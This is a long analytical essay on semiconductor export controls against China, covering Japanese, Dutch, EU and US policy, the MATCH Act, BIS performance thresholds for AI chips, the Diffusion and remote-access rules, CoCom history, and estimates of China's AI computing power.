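In the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), Nishimura said that Japan had made no decision on restricting equipment exports. He blamed the decline of Japan's chip industry partly on companies that had invested in closed, in-house development, and partly on American hostility to Japanese industrial policy, which had deterred the government from supporting large investments. Japan's share of the world chip market had fallen from 50 per cent to about 10, and he wanted to rebuild it with American and European partners. He did not say that Japan would restrict exports in return for their help. But Japan needs foreign technology for its new chipmaker, Rapidus, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the countries supplying it.

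Six weeks later METI proposed to require licences for 23 types of equipment, including machines that deposit films, clean wafers and print circuits. At a second press conference on 4 April (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023), Nishimura denied that Japan was following the United States. He said the rule applied to all regions and was not aimed at any particular country. He also said it was not an export ban, because METI would allow a sale if it found no risk of military use.

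The stated purpose of the final rule was to prevent military diversion. METI meant to supplement the Wassenaar lists and had taken account of other countries' latest controls on equipment, according to its summary of the amendment, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023). It used similar language about military diversion when it added more items in May 2025, some of them agreed among Wassenaar members, according to its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025).

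Nishimura's denial describes the form of the 2023 rule better than its purpose. In practice the rule treats China differently. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exporters would need an individual permit for each sale to China but could use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. An earlier Jiji report, *Japan to introduce export curbs on chipmaking equipment* (Arab News, 2023), linked the policy to China's military pressure on Taiwan and said Japan had acted partly to make other countries' controls more effective.

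The form of the controls still matters to companies. In *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令案等」に対する意見* (2023), CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that helps businesses comply with export rules, welcomed METI's proposal. It preferred a list of named items to the American practice of restricting any product that goes to a certain use, because a list is clearer and takes less work to follow. It also thought METI had sensibly limited the list to items close to being chokepoints. About ten Japanese companies had to apply for licences.

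CISTEC traced the idea to a government advisory panel that in June 2021 proposed cooperation among a few countries that own a technology and share policy aims. Like the Dutch framework, this suggests that some officials wanted such controls before October 2022, but it does not show that Japan would have chosen these 23 machines, or acted when it did, without the American rule.

### De-risking in Brussels

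The European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot decide whether ASML gets a licence. Member states jointly write the common list of dual-use goods, but each government grants or refuses its own licences. The Commission has contributed by explaining why Europe should restrict some trade with China and keep the rest.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in March 2023 that separating Europe's economy from China's was neither possible nor in Europe's interest, and that Europe should "de-risk" instead. The Commission's economic security strategy of June 2023 listed four kinds of risk: disrupted supply chains, threats to critical infrastructure, technology leaking abroad, and other countries using economic dependence as a weapon. Export controls on chips address only the leaking of technology. Much of de-risking concerns what Europe buys from China, such as rare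 earths and batteries, so a government can strongly support it without wanting to restrict ASML's sales.

The Commission has also tried to get round the deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In September 2025 it added items to the common EU list that the arrangement had been unable to adopt, including some chipmaking equipment.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea matter mainly because their companies make finished chips and memory. Taiwan pledged to support the American controls before the Dutch and Japanese had acted. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply. Taiwan has a more direct reason than any other government to fear the Chinese army, and it relies on American weapons for its defence, but we can't tell from either fact how much its officials would have restricted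 without being asked.

South Korea has been more cautious, partly because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China. When Japan proposed its rule, the South Korean trade ministry expected little effect on Korean companies and promised close consultation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions*. The ministry was commenting on supplies to Korean companies and took no position on whether China should get the machines.

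The United States has used permission to equip Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China as both a concession and a source of pressure. In 2023 BIS gave the two companies standing approval to bring in American machines. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the approval, then let them bring in machines for 2026 under annual licences. The companies now need US approval each year, which gives Seoul a reason to avoid open disagreement with Washington.

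### Exemptions and threats

The October 2023 US equipment rule gave allies a choice between controlling certain machines themselves and having Washington do it. It removed the 25 per cent threshold for US content on certain ASML immersion machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so even a small American component would bring them under US law. The rule exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list.

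At first the exception did not cover ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines, because the Dutch list included only newer models. For almost a year ASML needed American licences to send them to those factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its list, and ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would now issue the licences. Amuse on X cites this as proof that flexible negotiation works. It is also an example of a government restricting more machines to regain authority over them.

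Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had warned allies they might apply the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced equipment. BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment that December. It exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not Taiwan or South Korea.

American officials also asked for limits on servicing. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so a supplier that stops sending engineers and spare parts can gradually disable a factory that bought its machines lawfully. The Next Web (2024) reported that the Dutch government had been resisting such limits since April, and that Prime Minister Dick Schoof had said he would consider ASML's "economic interests" before deciding.

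A few days after Schoof's remark, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told an investor conference that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated" over time. In remarks published by TechCentral, he said the national security case was "getting harder and harder" to make. He also argued that the existing restrictions were already slowing Chinese chipmakers. The following March he said that Europe "shouldn't be dictated by anyone else" and that its leading companies might leave if they did not get enough support, as van Gerven (2025) reported in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*.

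Fouquet's company had a lot of money at stake. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. His remark shows that suspicion of American motives had reached the company whose cooperation mattered most, but it is weak evidence of what those motives were. American toolmakers did complain that stricter American rules let foreign competitors take their Chinese customers, but applying the same rules to everyone would also make the controls more effective.

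### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline for the choice allies faced in 2023 over whether to align their export controls with Washington's. The Senate's text covers every deep ultraviolet immersion machine and singles out factories tied to SMIC, Huawei and the large Chinese memory makers. Washington would have 150 days to act, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If officials then certified that an ally had not aligned its rules, that diplomacy had failed and that delay was causing material harm, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls itself.

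The House text, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved 36 to 8 in April 2026, allows 240 days and bars officials from using the waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice. Under that version, Washington could no longer accept a weaker Dutch or Japanese rule just because it was the best one available.

ASML could lose up to 9 billion dollars in sales under the US MATCH Act, according to an estimate in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's China sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The European Union also objected, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten said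 he would raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

The allies won a small change. Eastland reports that the version cleared for the defence bill on 3 December would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned this work. The new version still directs the administration to negotiate first and then apply controls outside the United States.

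### What the allies accepted and refused

The Dutch record is the fullest test of what allies will agree to.

| Year | What Washington wanted | Dutch response |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No extreme ultraviolet machines for China | Let the licence lapse |
| 2023 | Limits on the most advanced immersion machines | Wrote its own licence requirement, for all destinations |
| 2024 | Limits on two older immersion models | Took over the licensing from Washington |
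| 2024 | Limits on servicing machines already sold | Resisted |
| 2026 | Limits on all immersion machines, by a deadline | Rejected |

China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs immersion machines to expand that production. Schreinemacher had promised to avoid disrupting ordinary chipmaking, so a Dutch minister would struggle to defend the MATCH Act as an extension of the 2023 policy. The bill's supporters answer that SMIC uses the same kind of machine to make Huawei's AI processors. Both sides can therefore say they are applying a security test.

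Allied support seems to depend less on military purpose than the phrase "narrow and military" suggests. Two of the three Dutch aims are not military, and Schreinemacher said in 2023 that the government would consider controls on more ordinary technology if exporting it proved harmful to security. The 2019 case suggests that good intelligence, shared privately, can be persuasive. A broad list of controls backed by strong evidence might therefore win more support than a short one that looked commercially motivated.

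Lost sales cannot fully explain the Dutch objections either. China's share of ASML's revenue had fallen to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, less than half its share of equipment sales in 2024, yet the Dutch objected more forcefully in 2026. The MATCH Act would cover far more of the remaining sales, which may account for some of the difference. The rest is probably about who sets the rules. The Dutch accepted a longer list in 2024 when it gave them back the power to license ASML's machines, whereas the Act would let Congress define an acceptable Dutch rule in advance.

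Japan and South Korea offer less evidence, since neither has refused an American request so publicly. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, so Japan's restraint probably does not mean it has less to lose.

The servicing dispute also shows how a control that allies dislike could backfire. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the Hindustan Times that if ASML's engineers left China, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build its own. It could hire ASML's former local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Under the softened text, American officials would have to weigh that risk each time ASML asked to repair a machine. Dutch officials have so far made that judgement themselves.

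## Has the restricted set stayed small?

Between 2023 and 2026, the US went from asking the Dutch government to restrict ASML's most advanced immersion machines to asking it to restrict all of them. US rules on AI chips also grew over those years, but it is harder to say by how much, because BIS can add products to the list, require licences for more countries, name more buyers, or restrict new uses of products it already controls. If Belfield is right that the best AI chips are about one in 400,000 of all chips, the list of products is still short. The rules about who may use those chips, and where, have grown much more.

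### How the rules score a chip

Since October 2023, BIS has used two numbers to decide whether a data-centre accelerator needs a licence. The first is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so BIS counts it as two operations. Chipmakers usually do the same in their advertising, so TPP is generally the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

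The second number is performance density:

PD = TPP ÷ A

A is the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon that uses three-dimensional transistors, which most manufacturers adopted with the 16- and 14-nanometre generations.

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zeros. BIS does not count this shortcut, which leaves 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16, the number of bits, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4. The table compares the H100 with two related chips, using widely reported figures for the H20.

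| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

Under the October 2023 rule, BIS would normally refuse to let China have a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or one with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling weaker chips in a second band, which began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H100 and H200 have more than three times the TPP of the main limit. The H20 fell short of the second band by 32 TPP points on the first test and by 0.3 in density on the other, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

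The density test stops a company from avoiding the controls by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. A chip a quarter the size of the H100, made the same way, would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But its density would still be 19.4, so BIS would control it. Without the density test, a buyer could have matched an H100 with four of these smaller chips.

Neither number measures how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model. To write each word or part of a word for one user, the chip has to read roughly the whole model from memory. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read it about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 can therefore be faster at this job, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

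### Closing one gap after another

The first rule, in October 2022, also used a TPP threshold of 4,800, but only for chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading accelerator of 2020, met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the chip in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which kept the H100's full TPP. As a result, for about seven months in 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip with three times the TPP threshold.

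BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 and added the density test. To stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries, it also began requiring a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the company was. To stop traders from reselling chips from third countries, it extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that compares the chip controls with their Cold War predecessors, reports that some of these countries had begun importing unusual numbers of chips. BIS presumed that it would approve most sales to those countries.

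Outside data centres, only the TPP limit of 4,800 applied, but it still covered a consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090. This graphics card for computer games has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, and many objected to its reach. One commenter said it affected tens of millions of components, software products and technologies, each of which companies would have to check. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by basic American products. BIS replied that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible. Its 2023 rule narrowed them in some places by replacing a broad clause, which covered anything with similar performance, with entries in nine specific categories. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's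 *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported that the press already expected updates at least once a year.

The next gap in the controls was high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could design an accelerator and have it made in China, but it needed foreign supplies of this memory. Gregory Allen of CSIS, quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, pointed out that Chinese companies could still buy huge quantities of it because the rules had concentrated on processors. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to this memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor below the chip limits, so China still received some with each H20 it imported.

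The same rule added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and extended American control over equipment made abroad. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, compared with 13 added in October 2023. It redefined advanced memory too, according to Holland & Knight (2024), so a factory making ordinary working memory could now come under the controls if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, whatever the manufacturer called its process.

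In late 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei accelerator, four years after Washington had cut Huawei off from TSMC. Later that winter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks to deal with foundries that did not know whom they were supplying. Foundries and packaging companies now had to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise.

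### The Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the same week of January 2025, was a much larger step. Until then an exporter could send any number of H100s to most countries without a licence. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a licence requirement for the whole world, with exceptions for favoured buyers. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

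- **The United States and 18 close allies**, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
- **Most other countries** had a cap on total imports. Each could receive up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, unless a buyer won approval for a secure data centre. Small orders did not count towards the cap.
- **China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo** would still normally be refused.

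A limit on totals was meant to address two problems that earlier rules had handled badly. A trader could buy chips for a data centre in one country and smuggle them to another, and a Chinese company could rent chips that never left the first country. But the rule also restricted countries other than China, including Poland, which was in the middle tier although nobody considered it a military threat to the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes a broader purpose, close to the proliferation rationale, of keeping advanced AI from malicious actors everywhere while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions.

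The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private. Some accounts say that the United States required licences in 2026 for exporting certain Anthropic models. If so, the requirement did not come from this control, which BIS never enforced. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the H20, but its summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no such order for models.

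On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could break American export law, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS issued this warning on the grounds that Huawei's chips depended on American technology. In practice, the US government was now telling companies which Chinese products to avoid, as well as which American products they could sell.

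### Renting instead of buying

The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to American rules that, since October 2023, had barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that could not buy an H100 rented time on one in a neighbouring country.

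The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the renting of advanced chips in November 2026. A data centre needs a licence to rent Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, totalling about 32 million TPP, so the limit is a little over a third of that. It applies to one site or to several linked sites that share their work. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, because BIS does not think they pose the same danger. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

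The concern about the five added countries was resale. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that prosecutors have described smugglers using hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or tighter licensing. The exempt American-owned companies must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

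The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the remote access rule as enforcing an old restriction. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing limits. BIS also maintains that renting to Chinese companies has broken the rules since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with earlier BIS advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations. BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, which it would hardly have needed if the 2023 rule had already covered renting.

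But the November rule also made the restricted set smaller on paper. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the three tiers and the control on model weights, none of which BIS had enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, it restored the country groups used before the Diffusion Rule and added the five new destinations. The November rule was broader than the rules BIS was enforcing in October 2026 but narrower than those the Biden administration left behind.

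### A fixed aim or a broader one

The restricted list may have grown because buyers adapted while officials kept the same aim. Suppose that aim is to stop Chinese companies from assembling enough computing power to train the most capable models. When BIS restricted the A100, the companies bought the A800. When it restricted the A800, they could import memory for Huawei's processors or rent H100s in Malaysia. Officials would have had to restrict these alternatives too, so the list would have grown even if nobody in Washington had become more ambitious.

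BIS wanted to prevent stockpiling, so it consulted its usual technical committees on the 2022 rule but published it without a public draft. It told commenters that a six-month delay before the rule took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on machines and supercomputer parts. After publication, companies found problems that BIS had to fix in later rules.

The other explanation is that the aim broadened from denying China particular military uses of computing to holding back Chinese AI and chipmaking in general. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the December 2024 rules as meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its own semiconductor industry. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes the same rules in more military terms, mentioning the weapons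 that can use advanced chips. The two descriptions are compatible if any advanced Chinese chip industry is a military threat, which is how Kevin Wolf interpreted the 2022 rule.

If the aim of the controls stayed the same, each new restriction should block a substitute for something already restricted, and the stated reason should not change. Restrictions on items that don't substitute for anything already restricted would suggest a broader aim.

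| Change | Gap or purpose | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: density test, no link-speed condition | The A800 and H800 | Fixed aim |
| October 2023: headquarters test and 43 more countries | Foreign subsidiaries and resale | Fixed aim |
| December 2024: memory and equipment | Huawei's own accelerators | Fixed aim, if it always included stopping Chinese production |
| January 2025: Diffusion Rule | Smuggling and renting, but also the worldwide spread of AI | Broader aim |
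| April 2025: licences for the H20 | A chip good at running models | Partly broader |
| May 2025: warning about Huawei's Ascend chips | Use of a Chinese competitor's product | Partly broader |
| November 2026: remote access and five countries | Renting and resale | Fixed aim |

The H20 is the hardest case to classify. BIS had written the 2023 limits knowing that Nvidia would design up to them, and the H20 complied. Triolo says the 2022 rule was aimed at training models and that officials later realised the H20 was ideal for running them, which engineers call inference. Restricting the H20 broadened the aim if it had been to limit training, but not if it had been to limit military use of AI and officials had learned that inference mattered more to that use than they had thought. The second reading is at least possible, because the 2022 rule cites military planning and surveillance as reasons,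 and both depend on running models as well as training them.

Neither explanation accounts for the January 2026 rule, which opened a way for China to buy the H200. The administration stopped sales of the weaker H20 in April 2025 and approved the stronger H200 in December, so it was neither following a fixed technical aim nor steadily broadening one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) finds that the government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool in this period. The H20 and the chip design software that was briefly banned in 2025 both became part of trade negotiations.

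The controls may also have been less narrow at the start than the word "broadened" implies. BIS's first rule covered equipment for making advanced flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers. Flash memory is much harder to connect to a weapons laboratory than an accelerator is. Sullivan had already called for the largest possible lead three weeks before the rule. Both the broad aim and the narrow one existed in the autumn of 2022, so later officials could expand the list without adopting a new aim.

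In a December 2024 essay for the *New York Times*, Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS thought the strategy had two conflicting aims, to change the technology competition with China fundamentally and to leave the world economy undisturbed. He predicted that Trump would use Biden's tools at full force. The September 2025 rule on affiliates fitted that prediction until the administration suspended it, and the November 2026 rule fits it too, but the H200 sales do not.

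A fixed limit can also cover more ordinary products over time. If gaming cards doubled in speed every two years, one with a TPP of 1,200 in 2022 would reach 4,800 by 2026 and need a licence, although it would be no more useful to a weapons designer than when BIS set the limit.

### CoCom and the Bucy report

Western governments had restricted technology exports before. In 1949 the United States and most of its NATO allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which Japan later joined. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies to deny the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and it closed in 1994.

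*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the CoCom lists grew for three reasons. The Soviet civilian economy supported the armed forces, so officials kept finding military value in ordinary goods. Presidents used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour, for instance after the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan. Members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet army, so officials learned to refuse when in doubt. After people noticed that trucks from a factory with Western equipment had carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers. The Defense Department defended those restrictions in the 1980s, although *The Economist* noted that anyone could buy the machines in a thousand places.

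The modern controls are under similar pressure. Military-civil fusion makes Chinese civilian companies look like military suppliers. BIS put six Chinese aerospace companies on the Entity List in 2023 after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. A former Biden official told researchers, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard," and said the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies were pushing to expand it. The combined list may therefore keep growing even if each department's aim stays the same, which fits neither explanation neatly.

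In 1976 a Defense Department panel led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, tried to make the controls more selective. It advised the government to focus less on finished products and more on the know-how needed to design and manufacture them. If the Soviet Union learned to make computers, it could equip its whole army instead of having only the machines it bought. In the panel's view, controlling a few critical manufacturing skills would protect the American lead better than controlling a long list of goods.

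The advice did not produce a short list. The Defense Department spent the late 1970s compiling a Military Critical Technologies List with 15 broad areas, including software, sensors, computer networks and advanced optics. Officials found it harder to draw a line around know-how than around products because know-how serves both civilian and military production. The Bucy panel itself had blurred the line by arguing that widespread use of computers, even in business, should be controlled because it would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

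The 2022 chip rule follows the panel's main idea in restricting lithography machines, design software and the work of American engineers, but not in restricting finished chips. Accelerators are unusual finished products, though, because developers use them to make something else. A Chinese company that buys 10,000 H100s can train one model after another with them, much as a factory can make many propellers with one milling machine. Bucy's distinction between products and the means of production therefore doesn't settle whether Nvidia should sell to China.

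CoCom also shows the drawbacks of a long list. By the 1970s members were asking for thousands of exceptions a year. French companies sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, and the French government excused the sale by saying that the machines were only slightly over the limits and that CoCom did not work very well. Toshiba Machine of Japan had refused similar Soviet requests, but agreed after learning of the French sales. With Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, it supplied equipment that Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered this in 1987.

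These cases support keeping the list short, but they do not show that lists can only grow. According to the study, officials wanted to widen the controls during the Korean War, but by the 1960s CoCom had settled on a narrow embargo that worked reasonably well. The lists grew again as relations worsened and the arms race came to depend more on electronics. If the same holds now, a calmer relationship with China could shrink the restricted set, while a crisis over Taiwan would almost certainly enlarge it.

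### Triolo's smaller yard

Triolo complains that the United States never defined "advanced". He would move the 2022 threshold for logic factories from 16 and 14 nanometres to 3 or 2, and count only Nvidia's Rubin generation of accelerators, or the Feynman generation due in 2028, as cutting-edge. A standing panel of industry experts would review the limits regularly. BIS would stop spending effort on smuggled A100s and, now, H200s.

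He would lift every control on memory chips and reconsider the Entity List status of YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. Memory chips are easier to make than logic chips and do not need the most advanced lithography, so Chinese toolmakers can replace American machines in memory factories and then apply what they learn to logic chips. The controls also keep Samsung and SK Hynix from expanding their Chinese factories during a worldwide memory shortage.

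The editors who published Triolo's essay added a note with the opposing view, that advanced computing could shape future military balances and that limiting China's access is prudent even at a clear and rising cost. Supporters of that view can also argue that Triolo has misread the purpose of the limits. On their reading, BIS set the line at 16 and 14 nanometres because that is roughly where Chinese factories begin to make processors good enough for AI and modern weapons, not because it was the industry's frontier, and that point does not move when TSMC improves.

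Triolo notes that TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 on a 5-nanometre process. If BIS controlled only equipment for 3 nanometres and below, Chinese factories could buy American machines to make chips of the H200's class. If only Rubin counted as a cutting-edge accelerator, China could buy Blackwell chips, which have a TPP of around 40,000, more than eight times the main 2023 limit. Triolo argues that Chinese companies can get good enough results by using more of the older chips. That supports his case that the present limits are failing, but it also means that restricting only the newest generation would deny China very little.

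Triolo's argument is stronger on memory, at least in part. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked working-memory chips, so letting Chinese companies buy the machines that make those chips would help them supply Huawei with a part it lacks for its accelerators. Flash memory doesn't have that role. Triolo thinks the official reason for listing YMTC, that it might supply Huawei, is weak because Huawei would use the memory in phones. BIS could drop the controls on flash memory and keep those on working memory without weakening the military rationale much, though advocates of the largest possible lead would still object.

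Both sides find a regular review more appealing than the new limits. BIS already consults technical committees and says it encourages them to re-examine old controls, but most of its reviews have followed the discovery of a loophole, so they have tended to add restrictions. If a review took place on a fixed date, reviewers would also have to consider which items China can now make for itself and whether a gaming card still belongs on the list.

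## What the controls have achieved, measured against each aim

Triolo wants to shorten the restricted list partly because he thinks the present limits are failing. Other analysts, looking at the same industry, think the limits are working. They disagree partly because they want different things from the controls. If a Chinese company trains a strong model and lets anyone download it, that is a setback for AI safety advocates, but it may matter little to an official worried about missile design. If Huawei sells more chips in China, Nvidia's shareholders lose, but someone who expects dangerous AI by 2030 may care only that Huawei's chips are slow.

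To judge any of these results, we also have to estimate what would have happened without the controls. China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, but its AI companies also earn much less, so it would probably have fewer chips even without the controls. Few researchers have tried to separate the two causes, and most published figures describe the current situation but don't measure how much the controls changed it.

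### Restricted chips and the Chinese armed forces

The most recent evidence on military use comes from C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade. It searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

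These are small quantities. If all 56 chips were H100s, they would have about 7 per cent of the computing power that BIS now lets an overseas data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. A university could do useful engineering research with them but could not train a leading model. The true total is almost certainly larger, because the analysts covered only six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named. An army also has good reason to keep its most sensitive purchases out of public records.

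We also can't tell from the figures whether the controls reduced military purchases. A Georgetown review of Chinese military contracts from 2020 found that American companies had designed nearly all the identifiable AI chips. Five years later, C4ADS found American chips still reaching institutions with defence ties. But the first study covered contracts by the armed forces and the second covered purchases by universities and institutes, so we can't compare their counts to measure a change. We don't know how many chips the buyers wanted either, so we can't tell how far short they fell.

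*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls are slowing China's military use of AI in command, autonomous weapons and target recognition. Its reasoning is that developers with fewer and weaker chips take longer to train and improve their models, so the army gets new systems later. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure a delay in any particular system.

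There is also reason to doubt that the Chinese army is short of chips. By spring 2026, the chips in China probably had the combined computing power of about 1.8 million H100s. The armed forces could take the equivalent of 10,000 H100s and leave more than 99 per cent for everyone else. If Chinese weapons designers lack computing power, it is probably because Beijing has allocated the chips to others or because the designers can't use them well. Only a plan to run AI across all the army's units, which might take hundreds of thousands of chips, would strain the supply, and nobody outside China knows whether the army has such a plan.

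### China's computing power, including smuggled and rented chips

Researchers compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so it counts as 2.5. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up China's supply from four sources.

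| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range (90 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

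A second ChinaTalk writer, working independently, started from how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend on a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk claimed only to be right within a factor of ten.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the time, so Chinese companies had access to roughly 14 per cent, or 9 per cent without the rented chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and reaches a similar figure. It estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much computing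 power as all the chips inside China.

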